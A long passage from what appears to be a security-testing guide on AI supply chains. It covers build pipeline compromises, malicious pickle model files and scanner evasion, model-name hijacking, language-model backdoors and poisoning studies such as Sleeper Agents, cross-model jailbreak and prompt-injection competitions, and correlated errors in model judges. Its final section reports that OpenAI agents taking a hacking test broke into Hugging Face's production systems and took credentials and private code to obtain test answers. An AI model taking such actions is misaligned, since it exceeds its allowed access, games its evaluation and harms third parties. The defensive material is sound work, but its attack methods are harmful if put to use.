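A tester should reproduce each finding on a replica before sending it, and check whether somebody else has already reported it, because maintainers of shared code have little time to spare. huntr, a site that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software, lists five reports against vLLM from the last week of March 2026. Three were marked "not applicable" and two were duplicates. One of the rejected reports was about getting a Llama model to write malware, which is a complaint about the model and not about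 vLLM, the engine that runs it. Someone had to read all five reports, though the list doesn't show who or what wrote them.

A report can also be correct but too narrow. If it says only that "the settings function in LiteLLM lacks a permission check", the client may fix only that function. After finding such a fault, the tester should check every other administrative function for the same omission, and test every other field that can hold an address. If the client can't afford that search, the report should state what the testers did and didn't check, so that nobody mistakes a single example for a complete list.

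Testers both overestimate and underestimate reachability. For example, a hypothetical firm scans its systems and finds the vulnerable version of Starlette in 40 services. Only 12 of them use the rebuilt address to control access, and eight of those are behind a proxy that rejects malformed headers, so an outsider can attack four. A careless tester would report 40 critical flaws.

The testers also try the eight protected services from an ordinary employee's laptop and find that three respond directly, without going through the proxy. Anyone who takes over such a laptop can attack seven services in total. The firm should update those seven today. It should still update the other 33 afterwards, because a developer could add a new access check to any of them next month.

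## Testing build and release pipelines

A package can harm its users even if its source code has no flaws, because an intruder in the build and release pipeline can add something harmful that does not appear in the source.

A typical pipeline starts when a developer proposes or accepts a change. A build runner copies the source code, fetches the tools it needs, runs the tests, assembles the package and uploads it to a public registry. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. The registry checks that the upload came with a credential the project has authorised, but it cannot detect whether the maintainers meant to publish that version. Anyone who steals the credential, or can run commands on a machine that holds it, can therefore publish a version.

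A tester who examines a pipeline therefore asks:

- Whose code may run on the build machines? Public projects often test changes that strangers propose, which means running strangers' code.
- Which credentials can each step read? A step that checks spelling has no use for the publishing key.
- Which outside tools does the pipeline fetch, and could someone change them without the project noticing?
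- Who can approve a release, and could one stolen account do it alone?
- Does the published package match the source code?

Testers can find most of what they need to know about an open-source project's build and release pipeline in its public configuration files, which attackers can also read without asking for access.

### PyTorch's build machines

In the summer of 2023, the security researcher Adnan Khan found a misconfiguration at GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects. Khan (2023) explains in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that it would very probably have let an attacker insert malicious code into the standard images for the build machines GitHub rents to customers. GitHub paid him $20,000. Khan then joined John Stawinski, of the security company Praetorian, to look for similar mistakes elsewhere. In January 2024 they published details of an attack on PyTorch that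 they had carried out the previous summer.

PyTorch ran some of its jobs on machines it maintained itself. These machines kept running between jobs, so a program left behind by one job could interfere with the next. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* describes how an outsider who had become a contributor could run code on these machines without anyone's approval. By default, GitHub required maintainers to approve jobs only for people who had never contributed before. After PyTorch accepted the researchers' correction of a typo in a documentation file, the pipeline automatically ran jobs on their proposed changes.

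Their next proposed change installed a remote-control program on three machines. They waited for jobs with greater privileges to run there and copied their credentials. They used one credential to change the title of a PyTorch release, to prove that they could have replaced its files. Others gave them access to more than 93 of PyTorch's code repositories and to cloud storage that held finished releases. They thought they could also have added code to PyTorch itself by using one automated account to propose a change and another to approve it, but they did not try.

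The researchers went this far because earlier reports had often received vague responses when they showed access to a build machine but didn't prove what an attacker could do next. They also deleted their own jobs' logs to avoid discovery. A commissioned team can usually prove the same point by copying a planted dummy key, and it should leave the logs alone unless the client has agreed otherwise.

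Khan and Stawinski reported the attack to Meta's bug bounty programme on 9 August 2023. In October Meta said it considered the problem mitigated, but the researchers disagreed. In December it paid them $5,000, plus 10% for the delay. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's machines earlier that year and received $10,000, so his report had not closed the route. PyTorch then added several layers of controls, but it did not require approval for every outsider's job, which was the simplest remedy. Khan and Stawinski had not studied the new controls closely enough to judge them. PyTorch was hardly unusual, since Praetorian says the wider campaign produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties.

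A tester could have found this weakness without attacking anything. The configuration files and job logs show which jobs use the project's own machines, and the history of past proposals shows whether returning contributors' jobs ran without approval. PyTorch had over 70 automated workflows, so the review might have taken one or two days. (This and later time estimates are rough, and assume a tester who knows the build system.) The repair would take more work. PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour and had about 3,500 contributors, so approving every outsider's job would be a steady burden. Machines that the project discards after each job would reduce that burden, but they are awkward to provide where tests need special hardware.

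### From Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor

In March 2026, attackers used similar weaknesses to get from the pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner, into that of LiteLLM, which ran Trivy on its code. Aqua Security (2026), which maintains Trivy, has published a timeline of the Trivy break-in. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain what happened at LiteLLM in *Security Townhall Updates*. There is much less evidence about Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories.

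| Date in 2026 | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and take a privileged token. | Aqua Security confirms it. |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the break-in and replaces its credentials, but not completely. | Aqua Security confirms it. |
| 19 March | Attackers publish a malicious version of Trivy and redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on its GitHub add-on to malicious code. | Aqua Security confirms it. |
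| 19 to 24 March | The malicious scanner runs in LiteLLM's pipeline and copies its publishing token. | Dholakia and Jaff call this their "present understanding". |
| 24 March, 10:39 UTC | Attackers publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI blocks both after about 40 minutes. | LiteLLM confirms it. |
| By 1 April | Mercor announces a breach linked to LiteLLM. | Mercor confirms the breach and the link. |
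| By 1 April | The hacking group Lapsus$ says that it has taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. | This is the group's own claim. |
| By 4 April | Meta suspends its work with Mercor. | Press reports only. |

Dholakia and Jaff name three mistakes that helped the attackers: all steps of LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment, that environment held permanent publishing keys, and the pipeline fetched the Trivy scanner without pinning its version. The shared environment let the scanner read the PyPI publishing key as well as the code it needed to scan.

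Pinning a version by its label may not be enough, because whoever controls a GitHub project can point the label at different code. A commit hash can't be redirected in this way because it identifies one exact state of the code. According to the advisory that Wiz (2026) reproduces, projects that had pinned Trivy's add-on to a safe commit hash were not affected. After the attack, the Apache Software Foundation went further and blocked previously allowed outside build tools until it could approve them again. It warned in *Trivy Security Incident* that this might break some projects' builds.

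Some details of the chain remain uncertain. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) states as fact that the LiteLLM token leaked through Trivy, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes this. The update adds that the attackers seem to have uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, bypassing the official release process. LiteLLM had hired the security firm Mandiant to confirm the source. Integrity360 (2026) attributes the original break-in at Trivy to an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw", whereas Aqua Security's timeline mentions only "attackers".

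Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026), which cited unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed their datasets and secret projects. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) called Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of this campaign. The Record notes that reports tied the LiteLLM attack to the group TeamPCP, not to Lapsus$. Mercor declined to say whether the Lapsus$ claims were connected to the incident or whether anyone had taken customer data, according to TechInformed.

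TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites WIRED for the news of Meta's decision. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating and that a class action involved more than 40,000 people. These reports do not show that the laboratories' training methods leaked, but a laboratory that had removed LiteLLM from all its own systems could still have been exposed through Mercor.

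A tester would probably have found the weakness at LiteLLM in half a day by replacing the scanner with a harmless program that lists the names of the credentials it can read, without copying their values. The list would have included the keys for publishing to PyPI. LiteLLM paused all releases after the attack and, six days later, on 30 March, released a new version from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments.

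In a different test, Mercor could have replaced the gateway with a harmless package on a replica and recorded which keys and files the package could reach. That might take two or three days, mostly to build a realistic replica. Mercor could also have checked whether its systems installed new versions automatically. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the attack because its developers had fixed the versions of the packages inside it.

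### The TanStack worm

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites and other applications. It is not AI software, but AI companies also build websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes. traeai's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces an account of the attack by Tanner Linsley of TanStack.

That morning, a stranger had proposed a change to TanStack's code. A job ran automatically to measure the change's effect on package size, and it ran the stranger's code. The job's author had foreseen some of the danger and given the job permission only to read the source. But the job could still write to a cache, a store of downloaded files that jobs reuse to save time, and the release job used the same cache. The stranger's code saved altered files there. The stranger then changed the proposal so that it looked empty, and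 closed it.

Nothing visible happened for almost eight hours, until a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix. This started the release job, which loaded the altered files from the cache. TanStack had no permanent publishing key to steal because it used trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts a short-lived token that the pipeline obtains during a run. The malicious code copied that token from the machine's memory and used it to upload packages to npm. TanStack's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

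When someone installed one of these packages, a hidden program collected keys from the machine. If the victim maintained other packages, the program tried to publish infected versions of those too, which is why researchers call it a worm. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists packages from the AI companies Mistral and Guardrails AI among those the worm later reached. In May, SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported Wiz's finding that the key-stealing program did not work in the Mistral packages because the attackers had assembled it incorrectly.

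An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack had no alert of its own. Linsley admits that the project was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests and so drew attention, and that a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

None of the techniques were new. Linsley notes that Khan documented this kind of cache attack in 2024, and that the attackers copied the program for reading the token from an attack in March 2025. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes a similar route, from an outsider's proposal through the cache to the publishing pipeline, in an earlier attack on the AI library Ultralytics. Carta (2026) claims in *TanStack Compromised* that a tool called Depi mapped TanStack's weakness weeks before the attack. The claim is plausible, but it promotes the tool and needs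 independent confirmation.

TanStack had never audited its workflows for this long-known danger. Searching the configuration files for jobs that start automatically and run outsiders' code would take minutes, and checking the results perhaps half a day. The tester should then try the attack on a private copy of the project, by proposing a harmless change that leaves a marker in the cache and checking whether the release job picks it up. This could take another day, but it is worth doing because someone who read only the job's permissions would have concluded that it was safe, when in fact the read-only setting did not apply to the cache.

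According to *After cyberattacks* (Masiero, 2026), TanStack has since removed the dangerous trigger, disabled its caches and pinned its third-party build tools to commit hashes. It also considered accepting proposals only by invitation. The maintainers worry that this would deter newcomers, since people often start with a small proposal and later become maintainers.

GitHub (2026) made changes that protect many other projects. Since June, its standard tool for copying source code has blocked outsiders' code in the most commonly exploited situations, unless a project deliberately turns the protection off. GitHub also stopped less trusted jobs from changing the shared cache. Thousands of projects had used this build service, where the same mistake was easy to make, so changing its defaults does more good than auditing each project. Testers should now concentrate on projects that have turned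 the protection off or use another build service.

### Two devices at OpenAI

Infected TanStack packages reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reports in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the attackers took "limited credential material" from internal code repositories the two employees could read. Those repositories also held certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. An attacker with such a certificate could try to pass off a fake ChatGPT application as genuine.

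OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, reached customers' data or altered its software. It hired an outside forensics firm to investigate, though the public account is OpenAI's own. It replaced the certificates anyway and told Mac users to update their applications by 12 June. It delayed revoking the old certificate because this could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine applications. In the meantime, it arranged for Apple to refuse approval to new applications signed with the old certificate.

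After an earlier attack on Axios, another JavaScript library, OpenAI had begun to introduce a setting that blocks very new packages. The two devices did not have it yet, and OpenAI says it would have prevented the download. A tester could have found devices without the setting in about half a day by trying to install a harmless new package from a private registry on a sample of machines, but OpenAI presumably knew that the work was unfinished. OpenAI might have learned more from an automated search for signing keys in repositories that ordinary developers can read. The search would have taken hours and shown which employees' devices needed the setting first, though moving the keys to a separate signing service could have taken weeks.

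Waiting before installing new packages can delay repairs to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since July, GitHub's automatic update service has waited three days by default before proposing a new version, but it proposes security updates immediately. Even if everyone waits, somebody still has to examine new packages as soon as they appear. Security companies did this quickly for TanStack, but they may give less attention to a package with 200 users.

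### What a provenance attestation proves

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations. SANS Internet Storm Center's May bulletin calls the incident the first documented npm attack in which malware had valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, a demanding grade in a framework for judging how securely software is built.

To make an attestation, the build service signs a statement listing the package's hash, source repository and build workflow. A user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash and compares the repository with the expected one. If everything matches, the user knows that a run of that workflow produced the file and that nobody has changed it since.

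All of that was true of the malicious packages. Rapid7 (2026) explains that the attackers published through the legitimate link between TanStack's workflow and npm, and that the workflow had not changed. An attestation does not show that the maintainers wanted the release, or that all the code running in the workflow was theirs. Appwrite similarly points out that, with trusted publishing, any code that can run in a job with permission to request a publishing token can publish.

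Attestations would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attack. If LiteLLM had issued them for every release and its users' software had required them, the two malicious versions would have failed the check, because the attackers seem to have uploaded them from outside the official process. LiteLLM responded by moving to short-lived tokens and signed releases. These changes make the same theft harder to repeat, but TanStack already used short-lived tokens when attackers broke in. LiteLLM also decided to run its tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, which is a better defence against an attack like the one on TanStack.

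The next table compares five checks. The PyTorch column covers a hypothetical case in which Khan and Stawinski were attackers and added malicious code to the public source.

| Would this check have stopped the malicious package? | LiteLLM | TanStack | PyTorch (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry requires a valid credential | No | No | No |
| Users require an attestation from the official workflow | Yes | No | No |
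| Someone compares the package with its public source | Yes | Yes | No |
| A maintainer approves each release by hand | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Users wait three days before installing | Yes | Yes | Only if someone noticed in time |

Comparing a package with its source is the most useful of these checks for a tester to add, since it would have exposed both real attacks. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the matching source code and found no differences that suggested tampering. An automatic comparison after every release might take a few days to set up for a package like LiteLLM, which is mostly Python files. It is harder for PyTorch, because much of its code must be compiled, and two untampered builds of the same source may differ slightly. The comparison also can't detect an attacker's changes to the source itself, which only a careful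 review of changes might catch.

Since May 2026, npm projects have had the option to hold each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. The developer of nuqs, a small JavaScript library, adopted this feature after the TanStack attack, although a scan of the project's own workflows had found nothing wrong. He wanted a defence that would hold even if GitHub were compromised. Manual approval depends on the maintainer's attention, which a tester can easily check. With the project leader's agreement, the tester submits a harmless, unplanned release and sees whether a maintainer asks where it came from or simply approves it.

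## Testing shared models, model repositories and training data

Organisations share models much as they share software packages. One group publishes a model, others adapt it, and firms that may never have heard of the original build products on the adapted copies. A weakness can spread through the file, the name people use to fetch it, or behaviour the model learned in training. Testers can check a file in seconds, but they may never discover that a model misbehaves when a customer types one particular phrase.

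### Model files that run code

Many models are distributed in pickle, the format involved in the flaw that Oligo found in several inference engines. Loading a pickle file can run any code its publisher included, and the model may still work normally afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers revealed about a hundred models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them.

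Some model file formats are safer because they hold only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions to run. Hugging Face released one of these, SafeTensors, in September 2022, and GGUF, which is popular for language models, followed in August 2023.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while *PickleBall* included repositories of every age. New models seem to be moving away from pickle, but the old ones are still available, and some publishers who add a SafeTensors copy keep the pickle file as well.

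PyTorch also has a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list and has been the default since version 2.6. It also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format and found that 15.4% had at least one model the loader would block. Some library developers respond by switching the protection off, as those of the language library flair did. A tester should therefore search the application and its libraries for that setting, because a library can disable the safeguard even when PyTorch is up to date.

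Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. Most scanners read a pickle file without loading it and compare the functions it imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete. The lists are also hard to apply because the same function can rebuild a harmless model or help an attacker, depending on how the file uses it.

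In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source scanners on files they had built. They grouped renamed copies of the same file into families, which gave 70 malicious families and 65 harmless ones.

| Scanner | Families with a verdict (of 135) | Malicious families detected (of 70) | Harmless families flagged (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
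| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |

Every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, but it failed to finish on 48 malicious families, which its accuracy doesn't reflect. ModelAudit missed nothing malicious but flagged nearly everything, and adding the other two scanners to it changed neither result. Lan and colleagues note that the warnings about harmless files had some value, because those files used features that an attacker could also use. But a reviewer who sees 60 false alarms will probably stop reading them carefully.

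Scanners also raise false alarms on real files. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in their survey "unsafe", but the researchers tested all 21 and found them harmless. Their own scanner, DITTO, imitates the loading process without carrying out its dangerous steps, then analyses how the file uses each function. It detected all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. These results are excellent, but the researchers chose the test files themselves, so DITTO may be less accurate on other files.

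In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) designed three kinds of malicious file to get past ten existing defences, and one kind succeeded 63% of the time. They also claim that it is the first to defeat PyTorch's restricted loader. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, though a warning is still a good reason to hold a file back.

The travel firm can avoid most of this by accepting only SafeTensors files. If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can convert it on an isolated machine with no keys and no network access. To test the intake process, the testers upload a pickle file that only writes one line to a log, then request it in the usual way and check whether the line appears. They should also submit a damaged file that the scanner can't finish reading, because some intake systems accept files when the scanner returns no verdict.

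Even with a safer format, security depends on the program that reads the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes flaws in the loading code of two other model tools, Keras and Skops. Loading code therefore needs updates like any other software.

### Names that change hands

Most programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by a name made up of the publisher's account name and the model's title. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that if a publisher deleted an account, someone else could register the same account name and upload a different model under the old title. Any program that still used the old name would then download the new model.

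An abandoned model name is usually easy to notice because downloads fail. The danger is harder to notice when the publisher transferred the model to another account before deleting the old account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and downloads keep working. If a stranger then registers the old account name and creates a model with the same title, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's file.

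Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, let customers deploy Hugging Face models through their own catalogues. Unit 42 registered abandoned publisher names that were still listed in those catalogues, uploaded its own models under them and gained access to the environments where the services ran the models. It also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to publisher names anyone could claim. Google has since begun scanning its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have disappeared.

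The customers in this case had trusted Google or Microsoft, and those companies had trusted a Hugging Face name that belonged to whoever had registered it last. None of them had a software flaw that a scanner would list.

Testing for this takes perhaps half a day. The testers collect every model name in the firm's code, settings and documentation, then check whether each account still exists and whether the name redirects. They can also find names on machines that have downloaded models, because Hugging Face's local cache keeps download records and repository details, as Tech Jack Solutions (2026) notes in advice to incident responders. Testers don't need to register an abandoned name to demonstrate the risk, and doing so would not be allowed under the example scope.

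The fix is to request an exact commit hash instead of whatever the name currently points to. If the repository disappears, the request fails safely. Keeping a checked copy in the firm's own storage is better, because the assistant can then restart even if the original is gone.

### Backdoors in descendants

A model can have a safe file format, the right name and the right hash and still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. An attacker can create a backdoor by training the model directly or by planting examples in data that somebody else will use for training, which is called poisoning.

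A backdoor in a model can pass to models retrained from it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put one into a model that recognised American road signs, then retrained the model for Swedish signs. The retrained model worked normally on clean pictures, but its accuracy fell by about 25% on average when the trigger was present.

The best-known test on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic and several partners. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers have provoked. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught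 a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made it look safer in tests even though the backdoor remained.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors to study whether they would last, so the result shows that backdoors can survive, but not that they usually do. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model might weaken a backdoor by accident, but it could not tell from ordinary test scores whether it had.

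Distillation, in which a new model is trained on another model's output, can pass on traits that nobody would notice in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and it also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, which is another reason to include each model's ancestry on the dependency map.

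### How many poisoned documents it takes

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). The paper reports a large test of an assumption many researchers had held, that an attacker must control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would require more documents, because larger models train on more data.

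They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

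The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability of the tokens, so it is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up a smaller share of the training data for larger models.

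| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text did not protect it. Anyone with a website can publish 250 pages, but getting them past a particular developer's filters and into its training set is harder, and the study did not test that step.

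The test has other limits. Leading commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test on them. Gibberish is also easy to teach and harmless compared with a habit such as writing insecure code. In separate fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that made models obey harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean data weakened some backdoors, so a poisoned page may matter less if it appears early in training than if it appears late.

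The finding matters most to a firm that only uses models when outsiders can add to its training data. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how conversation logs and customer ratings are reused in later training. If the travel firm fine-tunes its assistant on past chats, any customer can add to the training data. The testers can hold 50 marked, harmless conversations through ordinary customer accounts and count how many reach the next training set. If most do, the firm needs limits on how much one account can add, and someone should review unusual repeated phrases before training starts.

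Searching a finished model for a backdoor is much harder. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years. Looking inside the model may be quicker. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. Anthropic had built these backdoors itself, and an attacker's might produce different internal activity.

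The testers can check whether the firm's own process would remove a backdoor. They add one with a harmless effect, such as ending an answer with a made-up word, to an isolated copy of the base model, then put the copy through the firm's usual fine-tuning and checks. If the trigger still works at the end, the process would probably let other simple backdoors through as well. If the trigger no longer works, they have learned only that the process stops that particular backdoor.

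### One attack, several developers

Bengio and colleagues warned that separately developed models can share vulnerabilities. Several large tests indicate roughly how often the same attack works on more than one such model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents built on leading models. The participants made 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 60,000 breaches of the agents' rules. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and neither a model's size nor its general ability predicted its resistance well.

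A later competition focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant, but some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several developers' models.

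*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider spread between models. The researchers rewrote forbidden requests as verse and tried them on 25 models from nine developers. The hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0% on one model to 100% on another.

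Developers have since replaced most of these models, and competitions reward people for finding attacks that work, so the rates do not predict what a live product will face. They do rule out treating two developers' models as independent, and they also rule out r = 1, since a model that refuses everything the other accepts is useful as a backup. The travel firm can measure r for its own two models by running every attack that succeeds against its main model, unchanged, on the alternative.

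### When a second model checks the first

Many firms use one model to review another's answers. This works best if the two make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on matching CVs to jobs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models guessing independently among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Some agreement is natural, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or design, and larger and more accurate models agreed more even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became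 more similar as the models improved, and that models acting as judges favoured answers from models like themselves.

An invented example shows how serious this can be. The travel firm's assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A second model answers the same questions and also gets 100 wrong. The firm investigates whenever the two answers differ.

If the errors are unrelated, both models are wrong on about 10 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 3, so the firm catches the other 97 of the first model's mistakes. Now suppose the models tend to fail on the same questions, so the second is wrong on 50 of the 100 that the first gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, as in the study, the firm misses 30 mistakes instead of about 3.

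The firm might not notice the difference. In the unrelated case, the models disagree on 187 questions, including 90 false alarms where only the checker is wrong. In the correlated case, they disagree on 120, including 50 false alarms. A manager who saw both numbers fall would probably think the system had improved.

Kim and colleagues' 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong. How often both models are wrong depends on the firm's own questions, so the testers need a few hundred of those with known answers to measure it. The second model may still be worth paying for, since it caught 70 mistakes even in the bad case. But the firm should not multiply two 10% error rates and promise its customers a 1% error rate.

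A program that looks up the booking and applies the refund rules would check cancellation terms better than another language model. For checks that only a model can do, the firm can show the model just the proposed action, such as "refund £900 to a new account". A checker that also reads the poisoned web page the first model read may obey the same hidden instruction.

### The breach at Hugging Face

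Much of the testing above assumes that Hugging Face delivers the file its publisher uploaded. The site has about 13 million users, according to Pradhan and colleagues. In July 2026 intruders got into its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and took the solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

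OpenAI's technical report, published in August, says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and took full control of at least one production server. They collected credentials for cloud services, internal code and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository, proposed merging the change and triggered an automated workflow. The proposal was closed, and the change was never merged or released.

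Customers lost much less. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there), and said the company had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently all connected with the test. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches.

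*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, rightly says of these assurances that finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not show that nobody could have shipped one. OpenAI's account of the changed repository shows that the agents had some write access. They were looking for test answers, but an intruder with similar access who wanted to reach as many organisations as possible would have had good reason to try altering a popular model.

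Neither company has published evidence that such an attempt would have worked. Users can't test Hugging Face's systems to find out, but they can check the files they downloaded. A firm that had recorded its models' hashes in June could download the same versions in August and compare the hashes, without relying on either company's statements. A firm that first downloaded a model during the breach would have no earlier hash to compare, though a partner might have an older copy. Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

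Hugging Face's investigation revealed an unexpected dependency on the providers of hosted models. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

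## Testing the loss of a provider

The hosted models that blocked Hugging Face's attack logs were working normally, but Hugging Face couldn't use them. A component can be a single point of failure without a flaw or an attacker, because its provider may have an outage, withdraw it, or change it while keeping the same name. Testers can simulate each of these losses by cutting or altering the customer's own connection, without touching the provider's systems.

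### Outages since October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud company, had a failure in its Northern Virginia region that lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that keeps address records for DynamoDB, a database service. Several copies of this software run at once. A slow copy overwrote the current records with an old set, and another copy then deleted that set because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB without an address, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

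Programs could reach DynamoDB again within three hours, and the after-effects accounted for the rest of the outage. Virtual machines already running stayed healthy, but AWS couldn't start new ones because the system that manages its physical servers relied on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, that system had so many servers to re-register that its attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. AWS didn't name any AI customers in its report.

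Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, failed on 18 November 2025 from 11:20 to 17:06 UTC, though most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file that helps a machine-learning model recognise bots. The file then exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's traffic software, which crashed. Cloudflare doesn't name the customers affected, but dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among them.

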